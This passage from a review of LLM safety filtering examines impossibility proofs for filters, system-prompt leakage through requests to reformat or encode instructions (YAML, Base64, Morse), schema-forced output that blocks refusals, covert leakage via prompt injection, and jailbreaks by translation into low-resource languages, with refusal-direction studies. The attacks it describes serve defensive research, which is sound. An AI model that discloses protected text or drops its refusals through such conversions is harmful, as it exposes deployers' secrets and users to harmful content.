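Glukhov and colleagues call a rule syntactic if it depends on the characters in a text and semantic if it depends on what the text means. For programs, they rely on Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can separate all malware from all harmless code. The theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. A filter could also be right about most programs, or block any program it can't verify.

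Their other proof applies to texts of limited length and is closer to the campsite's problem. It requires a semantic filter that forbids a text to also forbid any coded version that the user knows how to decode. "The beach is open until nine" is a harmless reply, unless the guest and the assistant have agreed that it stands for LANTERN.

Now suppose that a filter permits some texts and forbids others.

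1. Take a group of forbidden texts and an equally large group of permitted ones.
2. Pair them off, so that each forbidden text has one permitted partner. The pairing is a code.
3. The model can follow a user's instructions to apply this code, so any reply from the permitted group might be a forbidden text in disguise.
4. The user may know the code, so the filter must forbid that reply as well, which contradicts the assumption that it was permitted.

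The only consistent filters are therefore the one that permits everything and the one that permits nothing.

The proof assumes that the model can carry out any reversible code a user describes, that the user might know any such code, and that the filter examines only the reply. Real models often fail at the coding step, as Zhang and colleagues' three models did with letter substitution, although Glukhov and colleagues expect tools such as code interpreters to close this gap. A filter that also reads the user's messages might detect the code being set up, and Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't cover such filters or methods that inspect the model's internal activations. They also describe how a user and a model could agree on an encryption key in open conversation, so that a filter reading every word could detect the key exchange but not decode the reply.

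Another weakness of the proof is that it counts the sentence about the beach as forbidden merely because some code could make it a leak. For the campsite, it would be enough that almost no guest has such a code, and the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that makes leaks rare.

Glukhov and colleagues describe an attack that works on any output filter, including one that tests only strings. The attacker requests harmless pieces in separate conversations and puts them together afterwards. In the extreme case, the filter allows only two replies, such as "yes" and "no". Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish 32 possibilities, enough for the 26 letters of the alphabet, so 35 answers would spell out the seven letters of LANTERN. The attack works only if the model answers each question correctly and there is no effective check on the questions. For harmful content, the attacker must also know how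 the pieces fit together, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that this often rules the attack out.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, look mainly at input filters. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set and slow to solve. In the version they use, the solver has to compute

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq$$

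where "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$, and $p$ and $q$ are large primes known only to the person who set the puzzle. The solver has to square $r$ again and again, $t$ times in all. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help.

With $r = 2$, $t = 10$ and $n = 77$, the solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 at each step, and gets 16. The setter has a shortcut because they know that $77 = 7 \times 11$. They can replace the exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ with its remainder after division by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, which is 4, and calculate $2^4 = 16$. With large primes and a large $t$, the setter can make the difference in work as great as they like.

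In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the answer to such a puzzle unlocks it. The attacker then takes a program that writes ordinary prompts, using random numbers to choose each next word, and replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request. The resulting prompt looks harmless. The model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

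The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved, and that harmless prompts vary enough to hide the numbers. It also assumes that the filter is much weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this last assumption by asking why anyone with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model would still use the untrusted model. The model might be cheaper to run, but they expect such a filter to cost about the same.

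Above all, the proof relies on a model designed to decode such prompts and obey them, and the paper concedes that this behaviour may be contrived. The theorem establishes that such a model exists, so no recipe for fast input filters can work for every possible model. It doesn't establish that filters must fail on the model behind a particular application, which wasn't built to decode hidden puzzles. The paper's broader conclusion, that external filters cannot achieve safety, therefore goes further than its theorem. The paper replies that flaws which once looked artificial have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from users of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 2016.

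They have a similar result for output filters, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It concerns outputs whose harm is hard to recognise, and they note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to determine. An uncoded LANTERN is easy to recognise. The campsite struggles with the disguised versions, most of which need no cryptography.

### What string rules do well

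Keyword rules work best on text that has only one useful spelling, such as an API key, the long string that a program sends to identify itself to an online service. A key has no synonyms and no German translation, and a copy with one wrong character doesn't work. A harmless reply won't contain the key by accident, since there are about $7 \times 10^{35}$ possible strings of 20 random letters and digits. With a key, the false alarms seen with the LANTERN rule practically disappear, and so do leaks by translation or description.

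An attacker could still get a key past an exact search by asking for it backwards or with hyphens in it. But a key can also leak without an attacker. An assistant that writes sample code for a customer may copy a real key from its context into the sample. Nobody has asked it to alter the key, so it will copy the key unchanged, and an exact search will find it. Zhang and colleagues' results support this, since their filter stopped every leak in which the model repeated its prompt word for word.

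Keyword rules also use very little compute compared with running a second model on every reply. They give the same result on the same text every time, and a developer can find out why a rule blocked something by looking up the string that matched. OWASP asks for deterministic, auditable processes for critical controls, and keyword rules qualify, but they control only whether particular strings appear.

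The campsite could make its rule work better by changing the password to a random code such as "QV7TK2", which has no translation and won't appear in campers' rental requests. Spelling the code out with gaps would still get it past the rule, unless the rule removed everything except letters and digits before checking the text.

A stricter option is to list what the assistant may send instead of what it may not. Glukhov and colleagues propose templates, which are approved sentences with blanks for details such as a name or a date. The developer can check each sentence in advance, and a coded secret is very unlikely to match one of them. But the assistant loses most of its usefulness for conversation, and a user who can ask anything might still extract a secret bit by bit from which template comes back.

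String rules are more reliable when the recipient is a program. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that they could help protect the tools and data a model uses. A program that expects an exact input usually can't decode "Laterne" the way a person can. If the campsite's gate opened for valid booking numbers, a rule could require six digits from the assistant, and the gate's own software could look the number up. A description of a booking number wouldn't open the gate, and the assistant wouldn't need to know a password.

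## Requests to reformat or encode protected text

Many models that refuse to disclose a protected text will convert it to another format. For example, a guest might ask the campsite's assistant for the password with hyphens between the letters, or a customer might ask the garden shop's assistant for its instructions as a table. Neither user has the original text, so the model has to copy it to reformat it.

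### From disclosure to conversion

The garden shop's system prompt forbids its assistant to reveal the discount word, "marigold". Asking for the word directly is clearly a request for forbidden information, but asking for the assistant's settings as a configuration file seems like a request for clerical work. Models routinely turn notes into tables and lists into spreadsheets, and one that refused such work would be of little use. But the finished configuration file contains the discount word, so the model breaks its instruction by completing what looks like an ordinary task.

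To keep the word secret, the model has to consider what its reply would contain as well as what the request looks like. Sahu and colleagues at the test-equipment maker Keysight think models often judge such requests by their surface and treat them as harmless formatting, which would be a case of mismatched generalisation. They inferred this from which requests worked, without looking inside any model.

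Conversions do different things to the text. Some change the apparent task and leave the words readable, while others change only the characters.

| Conversion | Result | Would a search for "marigold" find it? |
|---|---|---|
| YAML, a plain-text format for program settings | discount_word: marigold | Yes |
| Line in a system log | 10:42 INFO discount_word=marigold | Yes |
| Base64 | bWFyaWdvbGQ= | No |
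| Morse code | -- .- .-. .. --. --- .-.. -.. | No |

### The Keysight experiment

Sahu and colleagues started with 80 system prompts for invented assistants in fields such as finance and healthcare, and used the 46 that none of the seven models had leaked when asked directly. After checking that each model could produce harmless text in each format, they sent every model the same short request for its instructions, changing only the name of the format. Another language model read the instructions, the request and the reply, and judged whether anything had leaked.

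They sorted the formats into four classes. Character-level changes include Base64, leetspeak (digits in place of similar-looking letters) and ROT13 (each letter moved 13 places along the alphabet). Symbolic encodings include Morse and Braille. Structured formats include JSON and two formats used for settings files, YAML and TOML. The last class imitates logs and network messages. The table gives the share of the 46 prompts that leaked from four of the models.

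| Requested format | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAML | 96% | 85% | 61% | 89% |
| TOML | 91% | 87% | 63% | 87% |
| List of files for a code archive to ignore | 91% | 72% | 54% | 83% |
| Comment in a task schedule | 78% | 63% | 46% | 61% |
| JSON | 24% | 59% | 37% | 67% |
| System log | 15% | 7% | 20% | 63% |
| Web request header | 13% | 13% | 20% | 33% |
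| Leetspeak | 35% | 20% | 13% | 61% |
| ROT13 | 30% | 4% | 17% | 24% |
| Base64 | 9% | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Morse | 7% | 20% | 9% | 15% |

GPT-4.1 mini leaked something from 44 of the 46 prompts when asked for YAML, from four when asked for Base64 and from three when asked for Morse. Sahu and colleagues conclude that changing the apparent task works much better than changing the text's characters.

That is true of configuration files, but the other task-changing formats fit less well. GPT-4.1 mini leaked less in JSON, system logs and web headers than in leetspeak. Structure alone can't explain the gap of 72 percentage points between YAML and JSON, because YAML can hold anything that JSON can. There are two other possible explanations, though the Keysight study tests neither. Companies may have trained their models to be careful with JSON, which Wei and colleagues identified as a weak point in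 2023. In their tests, an attack that combined JSON with worked examples got GPT-4 to answer 53% of harmful requests and Claude v1.3 to answer none. Or perhaps a system prompt already resembles a settings file, so YAML seems a natural way to write it down.

For the campsite, output rules that fail against Base64 would still catch many of these leaks, because the formats that leaked most leave the words intact.

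### Problems with the Keysight figures

The judge counted a verbatim copy, a fragment, a paraphrase or any useful hint as a leak, so a YAML file that printed the secret key scored the same as one that only mentioned a confidentiality rule. The team acknowledges this and reports that models often revealed only part of a prompt. The 96% therefore measures how often anything leaked, and the secrets themselves may have leaked much less often.

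The comparison with direct requests is also less controlled than it should be. The first version of the paper, which covered four models, describes the direct requests in one place as requests for the system instructions and in another as questions about the protected details, such as a key. The formatted requests always asked for the instructions. A model might refuse to reveal a key when asked for it but still print the instructions that contain it, even if the request mentions no format. The best control would be the formatted request with the format left out. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between formats, because those requests differed only in the format's name.

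The averages for the four classes look wrong. For GPT-4.1 mini, the character-level average is 41%, but the highest rate listed for any technique in that class is 35%. The structured average is 98%, above YAML's 96%. Unless techniques missing from the detailed table did far better, these figures must be the share of prompts that leaked through at least one technique in the class. Figures for some other models appear to be true averages, so the class figures can't be compared across models.

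The paper also has smaller problems. Some rates don't correspond to a whole number of leaks out of 46, which suggests that some tests used fewer prompts or that the table has typing errors. The paper uses more than one name for its Mistral model. The paper's summary says structured formats often leaked more than 90% of the time, but only GPT-4.1 mini exceeded 90% among the four models in the table.

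Even so, YAML and Base64 probably do differ, since the gap between them is very large on all four models. But the models are small or old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how an application built on a current flagship model would behave.

### Rewriting the instructions as explicit rules

The team also tested a defence in which a reasoning model rewrote each system prompt once, in advance, so the deployed model didn't have to do any extra reasoning. The rewrite turned a loose statement about confidentiality into a list of rules. These rules forbade the deployed model to reveal any part of the secret or anything that would help someone reconstruct it, specified when to refuse, and put confidentiality ahead of any user request.

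| Requested format | GPT-4.1 mini, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Flash, before and after | Llama 3 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAML | 96% → 63% | 61% → 4% | 89% → 54% |
| TOML | 91% → 41% | 63% → 7% | 87% → 61% |
| JSON | 24% → 4% | 37% → 7% | 67% → 57% |
| Leetspeak | 35% → 7% | 13% → 0% | 61% → 65% |
| Base64 | 9% → 0% | 4% → 2% | 9% → 4% |

The rewritten prompt made Gemini much safer, but GPT-4.1 mini still leaked most of its prompts in YAML. Llama improved less overall and leaked slightly more often in leetspeak and ROT13 than before. A developer who tested the rewritten prompt only on Gemini would greatly overestimate how well it works on Llama.

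Sahu and colleagues attribute the improvement to general wording and say they added no rules aimed at particular attacks. But they also say the rewriting added refusals for requests to transform or encode protected text, which is the attack used in the test. The example they print has no such rule, so it's unclear how many of the 46 prompts had one.

In the first version of the paper, GPT-4.1 mini judged the replies to the original prompts, including its own, and a larger model judged the replies to the rewritten ones. A stricter second judge would lower the rates even if the rewriting had no effect. As a rough check, Llama's leetspeak and ROT13 rates barely moved under the same change of judge. The new judge therefore probably doesn't account for all of Gemini's fall from 61% to 4%, but nobody can tell how much of it comes from the wording. The first version also describes a comparison between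 the judge and human reviewers but doesn't report how often they agreed.

A test on stronger models found a smaller benefit. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built an agent that learns which of 28 kinds of request work on a given model. It came to prefer requests for JSON on GPT-4o and requests framed as documentation on Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, and scored how close in meaning the recovered text was to the true system prompt, with 1 as the maximum.

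The average score was 0.719 with no defence. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered it by 6%, to 0.676, and an instruction that described known attacks and how to respond to them lowered it by 18%, to 0.587. On Claude, the plain instruction raised the score slightly.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Keysight's. A similarity score never drops to zero for two texts about AI assistants, so an 18% fall may reflect a larger loss of useful detail. Zheng and colleagues also used a much more persistent attacker, an agent that could change its approach after a refusal, whereas the Keysight team sent one fixed request per format. Rewritten rules probably help more against an attacker who sends only fixed requests.

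### Garbled encodings and more capable models

Even a willing model may botch the conversion, so the chance of a useful leak has two parts:

$$P(\text{usable leak}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{accurate enough} \mid \text{complies})$$

For YAML, the second factor is close to 1, because the model only has to copy the text. Base64 is harder because it turns each group of three letters into four characters, so "marigold" becomes bWFy, aWdv and bGQ=. If the model ends the second group with "u" instead of "v", the customer decodes "marignld" and can still guess the word. If it drops the first character of that group, everything after it shifts by one place, and the customer gets "mar" followed by nonsense.

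Encoding errors matter more when the secret is an access key than when it is a sentence, because a reader can correct a misspelling but a program rejects a key with one wrong character. If a model encodes each character of a 20-character key correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole key comes out right with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. At 99% per character, the probability is 82%. Morse code also doesn't distinguish capitals from lowercase letters, so an attacker who decoded a case-sensitive key containing 15 letters would still have $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possibilities to try.

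If a model gets better at encoding text but refuses requests no more often, the risk of a leak increases. When Wei and colleagues sent requests in ROT13 in 2023, 62% of GPT-4's replies and 91% of Claude's were unclear. They predicted that later models would handle ROT13 better and so give attackers another opening. In the Keysight study, 30% of prompts leaked from GPT-4.1 mini in ROT13, compared with 4% from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is consistent with that prediction.

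The evidence is thin, though. The Keysight results don't separate refusals from failed conversions, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may have either refused or produced garbled text. The judge also had to recognise the secret in encoded form and could have missed some leaks. Checking that a model can encode a short harmless text doesn't show that it can encode a whole system prompt. Greater ability may also prevent some leaks, since a model that handles Base64 well is better able to detect that it is about to disclose protected text.

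A secret in a model's context can affect its replies even when nobody asks the model to encode it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. But the researchers had trained decoding programs on each model's answers to harmless requests. The best programs needed only such answers to recover two-digit secrets perfectly from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, the best result was 82%, on Claude.

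According to the team, a model told to protect a number avoids it elsewhere, which leaves a statistical trace. On Claude, the decoder got 64% of digits right with a longer, more explicit confidentiality policy and 5% with a one-line instruction, compared with 10% for guessing. Following the advice to write confidentiality as detailed rules may therefore reduce direct leaks in YAML but make indirect leaks through the trace easier.

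Fairoze and colleagues say that more capable models leak more, but they tested only eight models, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The attack requires knowing the secret's length and having many sample replies from the same model, so it is a more realistic threat to a PIN than to a page of instructions.

Another experiment used prompt injection to make a personal assistant encode a nine-digit US Social Security number in a feature of its output chosen beforehand. The whole number was recovered in about 74% of trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 41% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while direct requests never obtained it. The technique is similar to the campsite reply about the beach that secretly stands for LANTERN.

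### Newer models

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes the largest recent test, which covers many models that the Keysight study left out. The researchers gave 363 models from the OpenRouter marketplace a random 16-character code and told them to refuse requests for it in any form. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to get the code out of each model and succeeded with 296. Only an exact copy counted, so the 296 successes don't include paraphrases, mere mentions of a rule or Base64 versions of the code.

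Formatting requests produced some of the first successes. Twenty-one models revealed the code when the agent asked them to fill in a form, six when it asked for a change of layout, and three when it asked them to save their instructions to a file. These counts can't be used to rank the methods, because the agent tried translation first and removed each model from its queue after the first success.

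Later, the agent tried configuration, log and data formats, including TOML, on 51 models that had resisted its earlier attempts. It obtained no codes in 601 conversations. The models that never leaked a code during the study include GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Three of the models Keysight tested, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had already leaked the code in response to other requests, so the two studies tested these formats on very different groups of models.

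With about 12 conversations per model, the agent could easily have missed a rare failure. If a format worked on a model one time in 20, all 12 tries would fail 54% of the time. But if most of the 51 models had such a weakness, the 601 conversations would almost certainly have exposed it in at least one of them. The configuration-file requests that worked well on small models in the Keysight study seem much less effective on the strongest models of late 2026.

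Reasoning before answering doesn't by itself explain this, because Serpa and colleagues got the code from OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which all reason first.

### Output forced into a schema

In the requests described so far, the user asks for a format, but the model can still decline in prose. Many applications remove that option. A developer whose program needs JSON can supply a schema, which lists the fields a reply must have and the kind of value each may hold. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Google both offer structured output through their developer interfaces.

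A common way to enforce a schema is constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, the software rules out every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

$$P'(v) = \frac{m(v)\,P(v)}{\sum_u m(u)\,P(u)}$$

Here $P(v)$ is the model's own probability for token $v$, and $m(v)$ is 1 if the format allows the token and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model would begin a prose refusal 95% of the time and open a JSON object 4% of the time. If the schema allows only an opening brace as the first token, the brace's probability becomes 100%. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) points out that the prompt and the model's weights stay the same. However, the model can no longer begin with the usual first words of a refusal.

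The model can still refuse inside the object if the schema has a free-text field, but not if every field requires a number or a code. *PhantomFill* (2026) examined what models do when a required field has no honest answer. Many invented an answer. Anthropic's Haiku and Opus mostly avoided this by breaking the format and replying in prose, Haiku in all 40 trials counted and Opus in 39 of 53. Strict constrained decoding would have prevented those prose replies. The only combination that produced no invented answers and no format errors was a leading model with a schema that gave it a way to decline.

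Those experiments concerned made-up facts, and the context held no hidden right answer. Protected text is already in the context, so the model wouldn't need to invent anything. If the garden shop's order form requires a discount code, the assistant may well fill in "marigold", and a customer who sees the completed form will learn the code without attempting an attack. This is an inference from how schemas work, and neither study measured it.

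Requiring a format can also limit a model's reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini solved 10% of a set of hard maths problems when it had to answer through a function call, a structured message to a program. When the call was optional, it usually wrote out its reasoning and solved 57%. A model that needs to reason before it recognises that it should refuse might likewise fail to refuse when a format is required, although maths accuracy is only indirect evidence. Models that reason before they start the formatted answer should be less affected.

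In most applications the developer writes the schema, so a customer can't use it to force a leak. That changes if the application lets customers name their own columns or fields, as a tool that builds spreadsheets might. The shop could reduce its risk by making the discount field optional and having ordinary code fill it in.

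## Switching language

Translating a request takes little skill because free software can do it. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text in a model's training data. The share that got past GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1% in English to 79%. In high-resource languages, the share stayed below 15%, according to a later review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

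Yong's team called the work preliminary. They tested one version of GPT-4, from June 2023, and showed that translation worked but did not establish why. Success varied among low-resource languages, so an attacker who can try several has an advantage over one who tries only one.

An attacker can use machine translation instead of a native speaker. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng and colleagues (2023) got unsafe replies to 11.15% of machine-translated requests and 10.19% of human-translated ones.

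### Ten models in 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, sent harmful requests to ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The main measure counts only requests that a model handled safely in English:

$$\text{bypass rate} = \frac{\text{requests safe in English but unsafe in translation}}{\text{requests safe in English}}$$

The models' mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

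The restriction to safe English replies matters because a request that already gets an unsafe reply in English doesn't need translation to get past the refusal. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests unsafely in English and 35 in Yoruba. If 17 of those 35 were also unsafe in English, translation can account for only the other 18. The bypass rate is therefore 18 of the 80 requests answered safely in English, or 22.5%. The totals differ by only 15 percentage points because three requests answered unsafely in English were answered safely in Yoruba.

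Counting only the requests that were safe in English doesn't rule out chance, though. Many applications let the model vary its replies, so the same request can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. If every request had a 20% chance of an unsafe answer in any language, 20% of those that were safe in English would get an unsafe answer when translated, even though translation had no effect. A bypass rate is easier to interpret next to the result of sending the English request twice.

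Migone used the same replies to compute the rate under three conditioning schemes that estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the scheme. A hypothetical example with two models and 100 requests shows how this can happen.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests safe in English | 90 | 50 |
| Of these, unsafe in translation | 27 (30%) | 10 (20%) |
| Unsafe in translation, among the 50 requests both models handled safely in English | 8 (16%) | 10 (20%) |

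Model A looks worse than Model B when each is scored only on the requests it refused in English, and better when both are scored on the same requests. Model A refused 40 harder requests in English but answered many of them once they were translated. Model B had already answered those 40 in English, so it had no refusals for translation to undo. Migone's results are good evidence that translation gets past refusals on all ten models, but they are a poor basis for a buyer choosing between two of them.

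### Bad translations and poor comprehension

A bad translation can distort the bypass rate in either direction. It may turn a harmful request into nonsense that gets a harmless reply, or into something too vague for the model to refuse. Migone found that the risk was highest in certain language families and that their ranking was broadly similar across models, but this ranking also correlated with how badly translation had broken down. If the translator fails on a language, every model receives the same broken text, so they may all seem weak there for reasons unrelated to refusal training. Broken text explains the differences between models less well, and those differences remained significant under every control Migone applied.

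Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), a vendor's account of a similar test, attributes the differences between families to how much data exists in each language. It found no meaningful effect of word order, the one grammatical feature it tested.

Other experiments suggest that bad translation often makes models look safer than they are. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that attacks on commercial models succeeded more often where the translation was better. It suggests that the low success rates for isiXhosa and isiZulu came from garbled requests, not stronger safeguards. When native speakers took part, the success rate in isiZulu ranged from 29% for one speaker to 79% for another, so conversational skill also mattered.

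A model that understands a language poorly may neither refuse a harmful request nor help with it. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak tests in African languages, found no consistent rise in attack success compared with English. The models refused less often, but they often didn't engage with the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell by 46 percentage points from English to Yoruba, and warns that low measured harm in Yoruba often reflects poor comprehension.

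All this fits the prediction from mismatched generalisation that refusals fail most in languages a model reads well but its refusal training barely covered. It also means that refusal rates and harm rates can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to none of 75 requests in English and to 35 of 375 requests (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), the same model refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. So it failed to refuse about 19% of the Bengali prompts in the second study and gave unsafe answers to about 11% in the first. The studies used different prompts, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if some unrefused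 replies were useless.

The *Translational Note* treats its figures as a lower bound, arguing that requests adapted to local culture would do better than machine translations. That may not hold in general, because *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers 59 languages, found that localising the requests made attacks more successful on Apertus 8B but less successful in most languages on the other leading models it compared.

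Newer flagship models seem much less affected, at least in widely spoken languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 a perfect safety score both in English and across a set of four languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53. The four-language set includes the English prompts, so its score understates the drop in the other three languages. If each language has the same number of prompts, those three average 0.49. Results from four languages can't be generalized to Migone's 78.

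### Whether the model recognises the harm

When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and failed to refuse. The response alone doesn't show which happened. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two failures using the refusal direction and similar directions inside open models, but they disagree about what they found.

Wang and colleagues (2025) claimed that models share one refusal direction across languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, summarises their experiments in 14 languages. Removing a direction computed from English made models comply in the other languages too, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. Wang's team explained that translated attacks succeed because the activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap too much outside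 English. But only one of the languages they tested, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, 2026) think models separate harmful from harmless requests better than that. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they still treated the two kinds of request differently.

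The team then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored every request along it. They reported the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the model usually failed to refuse.

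The score still separates harmful from harmless requests well in low-resource languages, but the team found that harmful requests in those languages scored lower overall, which would explain the missing refusals. Suppose that in English, harmful requests score between 5 and 7, harmless ones between 0 and 2, and the model refuses anything above 3. In Yoruba, harmful requests score between 1.5 and 2.5 and harmless ones between −0.5 and 1. A cut-off of 1.2 would separate the Yoruba requests perfectly, but the model still refuses only above 3, so it answers all of them.

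Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a bleaker result in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language they computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the same way as the refusal direction, and then calculated how much of the English difference the other language retained:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{\ell}}{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}}\times 100\%$$

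Here $\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}$ is the English difference and $\mathbf{r}_{\ell}$ is the difference for language $\ell$. If the two were identical, the result would be 100%. In the detailed results for Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the result was below 10%, and often negative, for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and 27% for Swahili in Llama.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova repeated Wang's experiments on Qwen2.5 14B in three new languages whose translations she could check. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English and 61.5% in Yoruba. The table shows compliance rates in the three new languages before and after she added the English refusal direction to the model's activations.

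| Language | Harmful requests complied with | After adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% |

An automated classifier did the counting, and compliance meant only that it found no refusal, so a confused reply in Tajik would count.

Directions computed from the new languages differed greatly in strength. Removing the Belarusian direction made the model comply with 93% of harmful requests in English, but removing the Bashkir one left the English rate at 6%, almost unchanged. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. It holds among languages in which the model already refuses fairly reliably, but if the model rarely refuses in a language, the direction computed from that language is too weak or noisy to control refusal in any language.

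Part of that conclusion depends on a measure that becomes unstable when compliance is already high. She divided each change in compliance by the room left for it to rise:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Compliance with Bashkir requests could rise by only 12 percentage points. When she removed the Bashkir direction from the model's processing of these requests, compliance fell by about 16 points. Δ divides the change by the room to rise, so this fall gives −1.3, while the same fall from 50% would give −0.32. The weak effect on English and Belarusian is better evidence, because compliance in both languages had plenty of room to rise.

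### How far the findings can be reconciled

| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues | Ivanova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral, Llama, Qwen2.5 and AfriqueQwen, 7 to 8 billion weights | Qwen2.5 14B |
| Direction from | Ten high-resource languages | English | English and each new language |
| Layer | The one where removing the direction reduced refusal most | Layer 16 for the main results | The one that Wang's selection method picked |
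| Measure | How well scores sort harmful from harmless | How much of the English difference remains | Change in compliance after removing or adding the direction |

A language can retain very little of the English difference and still have a high AUC. In the earlier toy example, the refusal direction was (4, 3, 0). Suppose the difference in Hausa is (0.4, 0.3, 5). The retained share is (1.6 + 0.9) / 25, or 10%, and harmful requests score on average only 0.5 above harmless ones, compared with 5 in English. If scores within each group vary by less than 0.2 either way, the AUC is still 1, because AUC depends on the signal's size relative to the noise rather than on the size alone, which is what retention measures. Aziz's team describe this pattern of a weak signal that still sorts requests correctly.

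The negative figures are harder to explain. They mean that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction, which is very unlikely when the AUC is well above 0.5. Oppong's team found negative figures for both Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5, but Aziz's team got AUCs far above chance for both languages in a Qwen2.5 model of about the same size. The choice of layer can't explain much of the discrepancy, since one team used layer 15 and the other layer 16. The remaining possible explanations are the prompts and the direction, which one study derived from one language and the other from ten.

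The prompts need more scrutiny than they get in either paper. Aziz's harmful and harmless requests come from different collections, so a direction that separates them could partly reflect topic or style. When the team tried their Gemma classifiers on two other sets of safety tests, the best one averaged over 90% accuracy on both, which suggests it had learned something about harm. For Llama, the better method reached only 77% and 71%, even with a calibration example.

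Ivanova found that adding the English refusal direction cut compliance in Tajik by more than half, which supports the idea that the direction leads to refusal by the same route in both languages. But this doesn't show that the model detected harm in the Tajik requests. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding a refusal direction, so the method can produce a refusal even when the model hasn't detected harm.

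The most plausible reading is that these models have one way of refusing, which many languages share, and that low-resource languages activate it too weakly. *SEDATE* (2026) adds some support from a different method, in which altering neurons shared across languages reduced unsafe answers in all seven languages tested. It is still unclear why the activation is weak, and the reason may differ by language. Aziz's team acknowledge that some languages will need new training because the models separate harmful requests from harmless ones poorly in those languages. Their 23 languages did not include Tajik or Bashkir, where Ivanova found the worst separation.

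### Training on more languages

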